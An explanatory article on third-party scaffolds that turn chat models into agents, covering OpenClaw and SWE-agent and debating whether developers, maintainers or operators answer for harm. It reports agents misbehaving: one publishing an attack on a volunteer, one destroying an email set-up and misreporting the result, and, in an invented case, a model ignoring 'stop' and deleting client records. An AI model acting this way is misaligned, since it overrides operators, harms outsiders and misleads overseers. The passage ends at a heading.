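# Third-party scaffolding that turns chat models into agents, and who answers for it

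## What a scaffold is and who is involved

A scaffold is software around an AI model that lets the model carry out tasks. A language model on its own takes in text and gives back text. The scaffold gives the model context, carries out the actions specified in its replies, such as running a program or sending an email, and calls it again with the result. A model and scaffold that work together on a task over many steps make up an agent. Some engineers call the scaffold a "harness" or "wrapper".

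AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google write scaffolds for their own models. Outsiders, including start-ups, university groups and hobbyists, write third-party scaffolds. With these, one party trains the model, another writes the software that acts on its replies, and often a third runs the combination for its own purposes. When the resulting agent does damage, or turns out to be capable of something nobody tested for, people disagree about who should answer for it.

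### Why a model needs a scaffold

A hosted model runs on computers that belong to its developer (the company that trained it) or to a cloud company, and customers reach it over the internet. Outside software connects to the model through an API (application programming interface). The software sends text, along with a secret key that identifies the paying account, and receives text back. The developer usually charges by the token, a chunk of text that averages roughly three-quarters of an English word.

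A model writes a reply by repeatedly computing which token is likely to follow the text so far and adding one. The result is text, though some models also produce images or sound. If the text contains a command to delete a file, nothing happens to the file unless another program reads the reply, recognises the command and runs it. Model developers now train their models to write such requests in a fixed format, which makes them easy for a program to pick out. Some developers also run a few tools, such as web search, on their own servers when a model's reply calls for them, and in those cases the developer supplies part of the scaffold.

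A bare model answers a prompt directly, with no tools and no loop. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of how engineers build agents, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "agent" for a system that pursues a goal in a closed loop. Such a system takes in observations, keeps track of the task, decides, acts, and adjusts to the results. Their definition excludes a single call to a model and a fixed script that does the same thing every night whatever it finds.

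### One bug, five calls

Suppose an online shop has a small program that averages customers' ratings, and it crashes on products nobody has rated. The shop's programmer has a scaffold installed on a laptop and types in a request to find out why the ratings test fails and fix it.

The scaffold sends the hosted model a first message in two parts. Whoever wrote the scaffold wrote the first part long before. It lists three actions the model may request (run a command, read a file, change a file) and gives the format for requesting them. The second part is the programmer's request. The model replies with a line of text requesting the command that runs the tests. The scaffold recognises the format and runs that command on the laptop. One test fails with a division-by-zero error on line 4 of `ratings.py`.

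Now the scaffold makes a second call. By default, a hosted model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold resends the entire exchange with the error message added at the end. The second reply is a request for the contents of `ratings.py`. The scaffold reads the file from the laptop's disk and includes it in the third call. The third reply contains a new version of line 4, which returns "no ratings yet" when the list is empty. The scaffold writes it into the file and makes a fourth call. The fourth reply is a request to run the tests again. The scaffold runs them, they all pass, and it reports this in the fifth call. The fifth reply is a sentence explaining the fix. Because it contains no request for an action, the scaffold stops and shows the sentence to the programmer.

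The simplest scaffold is a minimal loop, in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. The usual example is ReAct, a 2022 design in which the model alternates between writing out its reasoning and requesting an action. A competent programmer can write a minimal loop in an afternoon.

The scaffold, not the model, executed every action in those five calls. It did so on the laptop, with whatever permissions the programmer had given it. If the model's second reply had requested a command that erased the whole project, the scaffold would have run it too, unless someone had built in a check.

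The bill also grows faster than the task. If the first message is 1,000 tokens long and each round adds 500, the five calls send 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 tokens, a total of 10,000 input tokens for a conversation that ends up 3,000 tokens long. Developers often discount the repeated text, but an agent that runs overnight can still send a lot of it.

Guo and colleagues write an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H the harness, and they split H into six jobs. The toy scaffold does five of them. It controls what the model observes (the error message) and what goes into each call (here, everything so far). It runs the loop and determines when the loop ends. It also defines the possible actions and keeps the record. The sixth job is verification and governance, meaning checks on results and limits on what may run. The toy scaffold barely does this, since the tests ran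 the second time only because the model's reply contained a request to run them.

### The four parties

The developer trained the model. The maintainer is the person, project or company that writes and publishes the scaffold. The operator runs it with their own account, permissions and instructions; in the example, this was the shop's programmer. The fourth party is an outsider who may be harmed without having agreed to any of this. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI tools, described how Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer on the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an agent, which then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh for prejudice.

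| Party | Writes | Pays for | Sees | Can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model and the rules for using it | Training, and the computers that run the model | The text of each call and each reply | The operator's access to the model |
| Maintainer | The scaffold, including its standing instructions and list of actions | Programming time | Bug reports and download counts, but not individual runs unless the scaffold sends data back | Future versions, but not copies already installed |
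| Operator | The task, the settings and the permissions | Tokens or a subscription, and the machine | Whatever the scaffold displays or logs | The running agent |
| Outsider | Nothing | Nothing, except the cost of any damage | The effects | At most, the agent's access to the outsider's own site or accounts |

The table describes the simplest case, where an operator downloads a scaffold and runs it with a key bought from the developer, but real arrangements are often more complicated. When the operator reaches the model through a cloud company, that company handles the calls and can cut off access. A maintainer that sells its scaffold as an online service sees far more than one that only publishes code, and can shut the service down. If the operator runs a freely downloadable model on a home computer, no developer sees the calls.

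Payment has been contentious. Model developers sell access by the token through the API, but they also sell flat monthly subscriptions meant for people typing into the company's own apps. VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that third-party scaffolds had been running on Anthropic's subscriptions, which cost up to $200 a month, by posing as Anthropic's own coding tool. Anthropic blocked this use, which one user estimated could easily have cost more than $1,000 a month through the API.

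### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

A developer normally tests a model before releasing it, partly to find out whether it can do anything dangerous. The result depends on elicitation, which is the effort to use better prompts, tools, scaffolding or further training to get a model to show the most it can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model can do with better elicitation.

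In a hypothetical example, a developer gives its model 100 computer-hacking tasks in a minimal loop, and the model solves 30. The company has already decided that any model able to solve 40 needs extra safeguards, so it releases this one without them. Six months later, an outsider publishes a scaffold with better tools and error recovery, and the same model solves 45. The model was therefore already capable of passing the 40-task threshold when it was released. The elicitation gap is at least 15 tasks, because someone may yet write a better scaffold.

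A better scaffold can improve a model's performance. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent, a coding scaffold from researchers at Princeton, with the first experimental demonstration of this. Its designers changed the interface through which a model reads and edits code, but not the model itself, and the model's scores on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, rose substantially.

### From Auto-GPT to OpenClaw

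Third-party scaffolds first became widely known in the spring of 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small video game company, released Auto-GPT on 30 March, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the model it was built to use. The operator gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals, supplied a key from a paid OpenAI account, and let it break the work into smaller tasks. BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, appeared within days and worked through a to-do list that the model kept rewriting. Neither was much use. Auto-GPT lost track of what it had already done, got stuck in loops, and ran up charges of at least three cents for every thousand tokens it sent. One operator used it to build "ChaosGPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity, which neither OpenAI nor Richards had chosen. ChaosGPT got no further than looking up nuclear weapons and posting some rude tweets,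 and it did no harm.

Coding was a better fit, because a program can run the tests to check whether a change worked. SWE-agent and OpenHands both came out in 2024. OpenHands is a community project that began as an open imitation of Devin, a commercial coding agent. OpenCode followed, and by January 2026 it was popular enough to be at the centre of the subscription dispute. All three are open source, meaning anyone may read, copy and alter the code.

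OpenClaw spread the use of scaffolds well beyond programmers. It is a personal assistant that the operator installs on a computer and talks to through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat app, and it can work with the operator's email, files and calendar. The model may be hosted elsewhere, but the agent's stored state stays on the operator's machine, according to AI Engineer's profile of the project. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. The project went through several names, and he dropped one of them, Clawd, after Anthropic's lawyers objected to its similarity to Claude.

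When Steinberger announced the final name on 30 January 2026, OpenClaw had more than 100,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, and its own website had drawn two million visitors in a week. By 15 February it had 196,000 stars and 600 contributors, according to Willison (2026). A star is only a bookmark, so these numbers track attention better than use. The best figure for use comes from the project itself, which is an interested party. In July 2026 the OpenClaw Foundation wrote of "4.5 million new claws being born every week". It did not define a claw or say how many were still running a week later, so the figure is a rate of new agents and doesn't measure how many people rely on one. Even a much lower figure would put OpenClaw well beyond the scale of a hobby project.

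The code also changes quickly. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, counted 106 releases in the project's first 230 days, about one every two days. Version 2.0 followed on 30 August after a pause of nearly seven weeks, with more than 16,000 proposed code changes from 933 contributors. For most of that period, a developer testing its model in OpenClaw would have been using a version that was out of date by the end of the week. The new installer also looks for a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an API key or a local model already on the operator's computer, so the same scaffold can end up connected to almost any developer's model.

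By late 2026 OpenClaw is well established. A US nonprofit foundation looks after it. The foundation named ten paid staff in July, and its donors include the University of Michigan and OpenAI. Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia have built products on OpenClaw. New versions continue to appear, including OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1*, which added full backups. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026) summarises a first-anniversary interview with the foundation's chief architect, Vincent Koc, about winning over large companies.

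Steinberger announced in February, on his website steipete.me, that he was joining OpenAI. He leads a team there that works on improving OpenClaw, and he still makes the project's technical decisions. OpenClaw is clearly a third-party scaffold when it runs on one of Anthropic's models. The term fits less well when it runs on one of OpenAI's, because Steinberger has the final say on the code and works for OpenAI, although the nonprofit is still a separate body.

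## Three views of who should answer

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran several OpenClaw agents on isolated machines for two weeks and invited twenty researchers to try to break them. Someone asked an agent they did not own to delete a secret held in an email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped the whole email set-up and reported that the secret was gone, although the data was still recoverable. The paper lists five candidates for blame without choosing among them: the person who made the request; the agent; the owner, who had set no access controls; the framework's developers, who gave the agent unrestricted use of the machine's command line; and the model's provider, whose training left the model open to this kind of pressure.

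The agent itself is an unlikely candidate, since it has no money to pay for the damage. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) treats AI programs as technologies that people use, so the legal question is always which people should be responsible. Other scholars have proposed making agents legal persons. Shruti Rajagopalan rejects this in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but each acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace.

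Of the three main views, one holds the developer responsible, another holds whoever built or ran the scaffold responsible, and the third divides responsibility according to what each party could have prevented. All three have to serve two aims that the legal scholar Noam Kolt sets out in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), compensating the people an agent harms and making those who build and run agents more careful. These aims can conflict because the party with enough money to compensate a victim may not be the one that could have prevented the harm.

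### A bookkeeper's bad afternoon

An invented case illustrates the differences. A self-employed bookkeeper runs an agent on a hosted model, using a free scaffold written by volunteers. The bookkeeper asks the agent to remove duplicate files and, to save time, gives it full access to the laptop, including a folder of records for a client, a dental practice.

The first few deletions are sensible. Then the model mistakes three years of invoices for duplicates, and its replies contain requests to delete them. The scaffold shipped without a confirmation step, so it carries out each request immediately. The bookkeeper notices and types "stop". The scaffold adds the word to the next call, but the model's reply contains another deletion request, which the scaffold also carries out. By the time the bookkeeper shuts the laptop, the records are gone, and the practice spends $20,000 rebuilding them.

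Three things went wrong, and a different party was responsible for each. If the operator had kept the agent out of the client's folder, it could not have deleted anything there. A confirmation step would probably have caught the first bad deletion. If the model had stopped when instructed, whatever was left would not have been deleted.

### The developer should answer

The developer made the part of the agent that chose which files to delete, and nobody else in this case could have trained the model to recognise an invoice or to obey the word "stop". An article in Lawfare argues that a producer is "generally best positioned to address and mitigate the risks" of its product, because it controls the training data, the amount of training, the design and the safeguards. It can also spread the cost of accidents through its prices. Suppose 10,000 people run the bookkeeper's scaffold on this model,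 and ten of them a year have an accident that costs $20,000. The developer could cover every loss by charging each operator another $20 a year, whereas a $20,000 loss could ruin a single bookkeeper. The article refers to the producer of an "AI agent or system", which might be the maintainer when the scaffold is third-party, but the company that trained the model makes most of the choices the article lists.

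The developer also earns money from the agent. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that providers of AI services try to arrange their supply chains to keep control and commercial advantage while reducing their own legal risk. In the bookkeeper's case, the developer's computers produced every deletion request, and the developer charged for each one.

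The bookkeeper's "stop" passed through the same computers, so the developer could have detected that its model had ignored an instruction. Shavit, Agarwal and other OpenAI staff accept part of this argument in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper the company published in 2023. They write that when an agent causes significant harm while still running, whoever operates the system, or the hardware it runs on, could bear some responsibility if they could have halted it.

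A developer also cannot easily claim that scaffolding came as a surprise, because outsiders have been building scaffolds on hosted models since Auto-GPT. Ayres and Balkin argue that designers should answer for foreseeable misuse. Their example is defamation, since any reasonable designer of a language model would know that some people will use it to defame others. The same reasoning applies at least to ordinary scaffolds, but it is harder to apply to an unusual one that makes a model capable of something no one had thought to test.

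Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is one of the main advocates of using liability to influence developers. The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Liability for AI Harms* introduces his view that liability law may be the best tool for shaping their decisions. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks also favour holding developers financially responsible, and that both prefer existing liability law to new rules.

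How much a developer would have to pay depends on the standard a court applies. Under negligence, the dental practice would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, for example by not testing whether the model stops when told to. Under strict liability, it would only have to show that the model caused the loss, however careful the developer had been. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence can still push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) argues for changing the law. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds important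 gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

Self-driving cars offer a rough precedent. A policy brief from interface, a European think tank, cites the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle is autonomous enough. The comparison supports the idea that responsibility should follow control. It is a weaker guide to third-party scaffolds, because a carmaker decides what its software can steer, whereas the model's developer did not decide that the agent could reach the dental practice's folder.

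Shavit and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, raise a version of this objection. They note that a developer may never have intended its model for a particular agent, and that no developer can guarantee in advance how a model will behave in someone else's system. OpenAI had an interest in the answer, but the point is correct. Ayres and Balkin would reply that the law should make AI companies bear the costs of the risks they impose on other people. A company's inability to predict what its product will do is a poor reason to make a dentist who never bought it pay for the harm.

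A more awkward objection is that liability may discourage developers from looking for risks that society relies on them to find. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects the threat of lawsuits to deter them from both investigating and disclosing new risks. Some proposals would make this worse. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal framework for tracing fault in AI systems, would treat a developer as knowing about any risk identified in its internal assessments. A developer that never tested its model in popular scaffolds would have fewer such assessments for a plaintiff to find.

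Strict liability weakens this incentive because the developer pays whether or not it knew about the risk, and testing can reduce how often it pays. It doesn't solve the disclosure problem, since a published finding can still help a plaintiff prove what caused the damage. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation in advance, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate properly, which a country could combine with strict liability.

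Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, thinks it is too early for AI liability. In AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, he warns that social norms around AI are still forming and that judges without technical expertise could steer its development. Frazier supports a federal moratorium on state AI rules, but Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that this would replace emerging forms of accountability with a regulatory vacuum. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, where Weil is a senior fellow, adds that AI harms will probably be traceable to particular systems and to the people who developed and deployed them, but concedes that existing tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs, does too little to deter very large harms. Traceability is a good reason to use liability, but a court would still need another basis for choosing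 between the developer and the deployer.

The case against the developer is strongest for the ignored "stop" and much weaker for the bookkeeper's decision to give an agent unrestricted access to a client's files. If developers had to pay for every such decision, careful operators would end up subsidizing careless ones, who would have less reason to change.

### Whoever built or ran the agent should answer

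If the bookkeeper had hired a human assistant who deleted the invoices, the bookkeeper would have to answer for it, because employers are responsible for what their employees do on the job. Ayres and Balkin apply the same rule to software, arguing that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing an employee with an AI agent. The dental practice trusted the bookkeeper with its records. It had no dealings with the company that trained the model and may not know which company that was.

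The bookkeeper, as operator, also chose the scaffold, the task and the permissions that made a text generator a danger to those records. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, compares AI to farm animals. A farmer whose cows trample a neighbour's crops pays for the damage, whatever the farmer intended, and under the post's proposal whoever deploys a model would be responsible on the same terms. But it is less clear who deploys a model than who owns a cow, because a model and its scaffold can run on different computers. In this case, the model ran in the developer's data centre, while the scaffold that carried out the deletions ran on the bookkeeper's laptop.

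Suppliers of general-purpose goods are not normally liable for everything their customers build. A steel company is not liable for a badly designed ladder if the steel was sound. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, describes a similar tradition in communications, where a phone company can carry a conversation about a crime without being liable for it, while a newspaper is liable for what it prints. People who want to protect developers treat them more like the phone company. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls frontier AI a platform technology and proposes to shield developers from tort claims over users' misuse, to encourage them to join a private oversight scheme. The shield would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. One fallback is a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which an injured person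 could try to rebut.

The White House took a similar position in March 2026, when its national policy framework recommended that states not hold developers liable for third parties' unlawful use of their models (Tran 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). This looks inconsistent with the support for developer liability that Bessent and Sacks have since expressed. The two positions are compatible if users answer for crimes they commit with a model and developers answer for models that go out of control. But arguments about criminals and rogue AI leave out many ordinary accidents, such as the one in which the bookkeeper broke no law and the model just kept deleting files.

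Critics reply that a model is nothing like a phone line, because it composes the message. Schneier reports that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries, treating them as an expression of Google's business activities and rejecting the defence that users can check for themselves. This is a real problem for the phone-company comparison, but Google also wrote the software around the model and ran the whole service. The ruling would therefore be consistent even with the proposed shield, which leaves developers liable for their own use of their models. In the bookkeeper's case, by contrast, the developer produced the request to delete the files and somebody else's software carried it out.

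It can also be unfair to operators. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticizes current rules for exposing the human supervisor who approves an agent's last step, but not the designer of the memory or retrieval software that caused the error. Many people who install a personal assistant cannot judge what "full access" involves. Ayres and Balkin address this with a reasonable-person standard, under which someone who uses a model today should know that it makes mistakes and should check its work. They expect this duty to ease if models become reliable enough. Shavit and colleagues would also vary the burden with the setting. A doctor using a diagnostic agent in a hospital may carry more responsibility than a patient using a consumer app. A bookkeeper handling other people's records is closer to the doctor than to the patient.

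Rajagopalan, as quoted by Marginal Revolution, observes that agents now act on outside systems, sometimes with no identifiable human in a position to bear responsibility. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each agent an identifier linked to its user, which a bank or other third party could demand before a high-stakes transaction. The key sent with each call to a hosted model already partly serves this purpose, but the developer or cloud company holds the account records, so someone who wants to sue an anonymous operator will usually need the developer's help.

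#### Volunteers, companies and operators

So far the maintainer has been overlooked, but people who agree that the developer should not pay still have to choose between the maintainer and the operator. Much of the older writing treats these two as one party. Shavit and colleagues divide responsibility among a model developer, a user and a "system deployer", who builds and operates the system around the model. That definition fits a company selling an agent as an online service, but with a downloaded scaffold, the volunteers build the system and the bookkeeper operates it. It may then be unclear which of them has the duties that the white paper gives to the system deployer, such as asking for approval before risky actions.

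The email accident in *Agents of Chaos* shows how easily the maintainer's choices get confused with the operator's. In its discussion of blame, the paper attributes the agent's unrestricted command-line access to the framework's developers, but its description of the experiment lists that access among the researchers' own choices. The same description mentions that OpenClaw, when installed on a personal machine, would by default have access to all the files, credentials and services there. A maintainer can therefore offer dangerous defaults, and an operator can accept them or add to them.

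Volunteers have a good case for not being held responsible. They earn nothing from the bookkeeper, never agreed to look after a dental practice's records, and usually cannot see how people use their code or withdraw copies already installed. Anyone may read the code before running it. If publishing a useful program could cost a volunteer $20,000, many would stop, and everyone who had used their work safely would lose it. The volunteers in this case might also be unable to pay that much, even together.

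The argument against them is that most people keep a program's default settings, so one maintainer's decision to omit a confirmation step can affect thousands of laptops. That decision is just as important when the software is free, but others can reasonably expect less of an unpaid hobbyist. A clear warning that the scaffold deletes files without confirmation may be about as much as a court should require.

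A company that sells a scaffold has fewer excuses because it can charge for the risk, buy insurance, and monitor use if it runs the scaffold online. Some laws already make this distinction. According to Axios, the EU's new product-liability rules, which begin to apply this month, cover defective commercial AI software. The OpenClaw Foundation is harder to classify. It gives its software away, but it has paid staff and corporate donors, so it could afford a few more precautions than a small student project.

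On this view, the bookkeeper should pay the dental practice and could then try to recover some of the money from the maintainers. That would probably fail if the maintainers were volunteers, but it would have a much better chance if they were a company that had advertised the scaffold as safe for client records.

### Each party should answer for what it could cheaply have prevented

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and later a judge, proposed a different way to choose in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Accidents and precautions both cost money, and Calabresi wanted to minimise the total. The law can do this by placing the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take the precaution whenever it costs less than the accidents it prevents. A court does not need to find that the party behaved badly.

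Return to the 10,000 operators and their ten accidents a year, which cost $200,000 in total. Suppose the possible precautions look like this:

| Party | Precaution | Cost in a year | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | Make the scaffold ask before it deletes anything | $5,000 of programming, plus $30,000 of operators' time spent clicking "yes" | 8 in 10, or $160,000 |
| Operators | Spend an hour each limiting what the agent can reach | $500,000 | 9 in 10, or $180,000 |
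| Developer | Train the model to obey "stop" more reliably | $1 million | 5 in 10, or $100,000 |

The maintainers are the cheapest cost avoiders here, because $35,000 prevents $160,000 of losses. Each of the other precautions costs more than it saves.

But small changes to the facts give different answers. The developer's training would improve the model in every scaffold. If 100 scaffolds each had this many operators and accidents, the same $1 million would prevent $10 million of losses. Or suppose all ten accidents happen to the 500 operators who handle other people's records. An hour of care from each of them would cost $25,000 in total and prevent $180,000 of losses. Those operators, including the bookkeeper, would then be the cheapest cost avoiders.

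A court will rarely have numbers like these. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed that, instead of doing the calculation itself, the court should ask which party was best placed to compare the costs and act on the result. This helps a little in the bookkeeper's case. The bookkeeper knew whose records were in the folder, the volunteers knew that their scaffold did not require confirmation before deleting, and the developer had the text of every call, which would help it estimate how often its model fails to stop when instructed.

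Several parties can often reduce the same risk, so modern versions of the argument usually divide the loss among them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes its rule from Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law: liability should fall on the party that can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost. But if several parties can reduce the harm, any that faces no liability will invest too little in prevention. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a broader test, which makes responsibility depend on each actor's "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity". Under this test, a volunteer might rank high on contribution but low on most of the other factors.

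Shavit and colleagues illustrate the overlap with an agent that is supposed to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake but instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have kept control of the money. Even the airline could have asked for a human's consent. They propose that the industry agree on baseline practices for each party. After an accident, a court or insurer could then look for whoever had failed to follow them.

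On this view, every party is partly responsible for the deleted invoices. The bookkeeper should have limited the agent's access to the folder. The maintainers should have included a confirmation step, although it would have been an imperfect safeguard, since Shavit and colleagues warn that people who must approve many actions quickly stop thinking about each one. The developer should have trained the model to stop, but its share of the responsibility may be smaller than it first appears. A scaffold can end its own loop when the operator types "stop", without sending the word to the model, and a few lines of code to do this might have helped more than extensive training. Shavit and colleagues would have system deployers make sure that users can always shut an agent down.

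Many people support dividing responsibility in some way. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy models should bear some when their choices contribute to the harm. Ayres and Balkin would set each company's duty by its role in producing the system, so their paper supports parts of all three views. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push in Congress to make both the makers and the users of advanced models liable.

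The obvious danger is that each party will blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) finds that every boundary between organisations in an AI supply chain gives them an opportunity to deflect blame. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a less obvious version of the problem, in which each company takes responsibility for its own component and may ignore harm elsewhere. In the bookkeeper's case, the dental practice would still be $20,000 poorer while the other parties blamed each other. The developer could truthfully argue that the scaffold needed a confirmation step. The maintainers could reply that nobody should have pointed the agent at a client's records, and the bookkeeper could reply that the model should have stopped.

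Shavit and colleagues anticipate this and want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. A common way to do this is to let the victim collect the full amount from any one responsible party, which must then recover the other shares itself. The practice could collect from the bookkeeper, or from the developer if the bookkeeper had no money. This protects victims well, but it can lead to much the same result as the developer view. When the operator is broke and the maintainers are volunteers, the richest party may pay for nearly everything, whatever its share of the responsibility.

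Dividing blame also requires someone to know what happened, and the parties often cannot see far along the chain. A company may know little about organisations only one or two steps away, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon". *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of system prompts, the standing instructions that companies add to a model's input. If a model becomes biased against a group, a company may be unable to tell whether its own prompt, someone else's or the combination caused it. A review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper in Jotwell concludes that there is often no single entity that a court could legitimately hold accountable. Cobbe and colleagues are slightly more cautious, saying that a single organisation may sometimes be the right one to hold accountable but that identifying it has become much harder.

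This objection is strong for gradual harms such as bias but weaker for the deleted invoices, where a good log would contain the permissions, each deletion request and the ignored "stop". Even without a log, a court can sometimes infer fault from the accident. Lior's example in Axios is a self-driving car that runs a red light, where nobody needs to inspect the software to see that something went wrong. That inference would show that the agent had failed, but not how much of the failure came from the model and how much from the scaffold, which the court would need to know to divide the damages.

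### The questions that divide them

Some of this disagreement is about fairness, and no experiment will settle it. A surprising amount depends on facts:

- How does a scaffold make the same model more capable? If it mostly draws out abilities that the model already had, the developer created the dangerous part. If it supplies something the model lacked, more of the responsibility belongs to the maintainer.
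- How much does a scaffold add? A gain of two percentage points on a test is a poor reason to shift responsibility, while a gain that turns a harmless model into a competent hacker is a very good one.
- Does the gain shrink as models improve? If it does, the maintainer's contribution matters less with each new model, although the scaffold still determines what the agent can touch.
- Do developers' safety tests allow for scaffolds that outsiders will write later? A developer that tests only a simple loop is badly placed to call a better scaffold unforeseeable.
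- What have operators and maintainers agreed to in usage policies and API terms? A contract can move a loss between the developer and its customer, but the dental practice never signed it.
- Can anyone see what a scaffold is doing and stop it in time? The case for developer responsibility assumes that developers can learn something useful from the calls they process.
- What does the law already assign to each party? Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share legal responsibility for their instructions.

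## How a scaffold makes the same model more capable

A scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, so any gain has to come from what the software shows the model, what it does with the replies, and how often it calls the model again. Guo and colleagues list the weaknesses a scaffold has to work around: a model makes things up, can take in only so much text at once, keeps little between calls, reacts to small changes in wording, and is poor at checking its own long pieces of work.

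### Tools and well-designed commands

A bare model can draw only on its training data and its prompt, and it can write about the world but not act on it. Tools ease both limits because the scaffold can look things up and act on the model's replies. Tool design also matters. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) compared a model using an ordinary Linux command line with the same model using commands designed for it.

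The ordinary command line suits people better than models. A search can return thousands of irrelevant lines, which take up room in every later call. A successful edit returns nothing, so the model's next reply is based on a guess about what the file now contains. The open-source SWE-agent added a few simpler commands. A search with more than 50 results returns only a suggestion to narrow the query. A viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time, and a single command replaces a range of lines and displays the changed passage. Yang and colleagues also tested viewers that showed 30 lines or the whole file, and both did worse than the 100-line version.

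### Feedback from running code

A model alone cannot test the programs it writes, but a scaffold can run them and return any error messages. SWE-agent usually begins by searching for the faulty code or writing a short script that reproduces the bug. From the fifth turn on, its two most common actions are editing a file and running it.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared six scaffolds and examined 192 moments when a run had visibly failed. In 180 of them, the model responded without prompting from the scaffold. When it responded with a diagnosis or a targeted fix, the problem was resolved in 116 of 133 cases. The scaffold's contribution was to report the failure to the model in a form it could use.

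One pair of runs shows how much the scaffold can matter. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, had to move some text in an image. In two different scaffolds, it wrote a command that left the image editor GIMP waiting indefinitely for input. openJiuwen, an open agent framework, stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout message. The model then worked out that its script lacked a command to quit GIMP, and it finished the task in 11 minutes. PI, an open scaffold with just four tools, puts no time limit on commands by default, so the model got no message and had no chance to diagnose the mistake. The run sat idle until its 40-minute deadline.

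### Memory and summaries

Each call to a hosted model has a maximum length. A scaffold that resends the whole history will eventually hit that limit, so most scaffolds shorten it. SWE-agent keeps the last five results in full and collapses each older one into a single line. openJiuwen summarises the history when it grows too long. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, it reduced 1,450 messages (about 834,000 tokens) to three (about 7,800 tokens). The summary still recorded where the output belonged, the scores so far, the approaches already rejected and where to resume.

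Shortening the history can also remove a model's earlier mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best of these fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the earlier turns. Models made more new errors when the history contained more old ones, and bigger models were no better in this respect. Models trained to reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. For other models, a scaffold can help by removing old mistakes from the history. SWE-agent does a little of this. When a model sends a valid reply after several badly formatted ones in a row, SWE-agent drops all but the first error message.

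*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that summaries may drop safety constraints given at the start, because a summary is written to help with the task and a rule that has not yet come up can seem irrelevant to it. If the bookkeeper had told the agent to stay out of the dental practice's folder, a summary could have dropped that instruction a few hours later, just before the agent reached the folder.

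### Plans and sub-agents

On a long task, the model loses track of the goal as details accumulate. BabyAGI's to-do list was an early remedy, and many scaffolds now include a written plan in every call. Some also split the work among sub-agents. Magentic-One, an open scaffold from Microsoft, has an orchestrator that directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. When the orchestrator replies with an instruction, such as to find a museum's opening hours, the scaffold starts a separate series of calls to carry it out. The web surfer may read 40 pages, but only its one-sentence report goes into the orchestrator's context. All of these agents can be the same model with different instructions.

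Splitting the work among agents also means that an early mistake can affect much of the later work. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent scaffolds, including Magentic-One. The error that caused the failure typically appeared 18% of the way through the run, most often as a bad decision or an invented fact, and the other agents then built on it.

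### Checking and retrying

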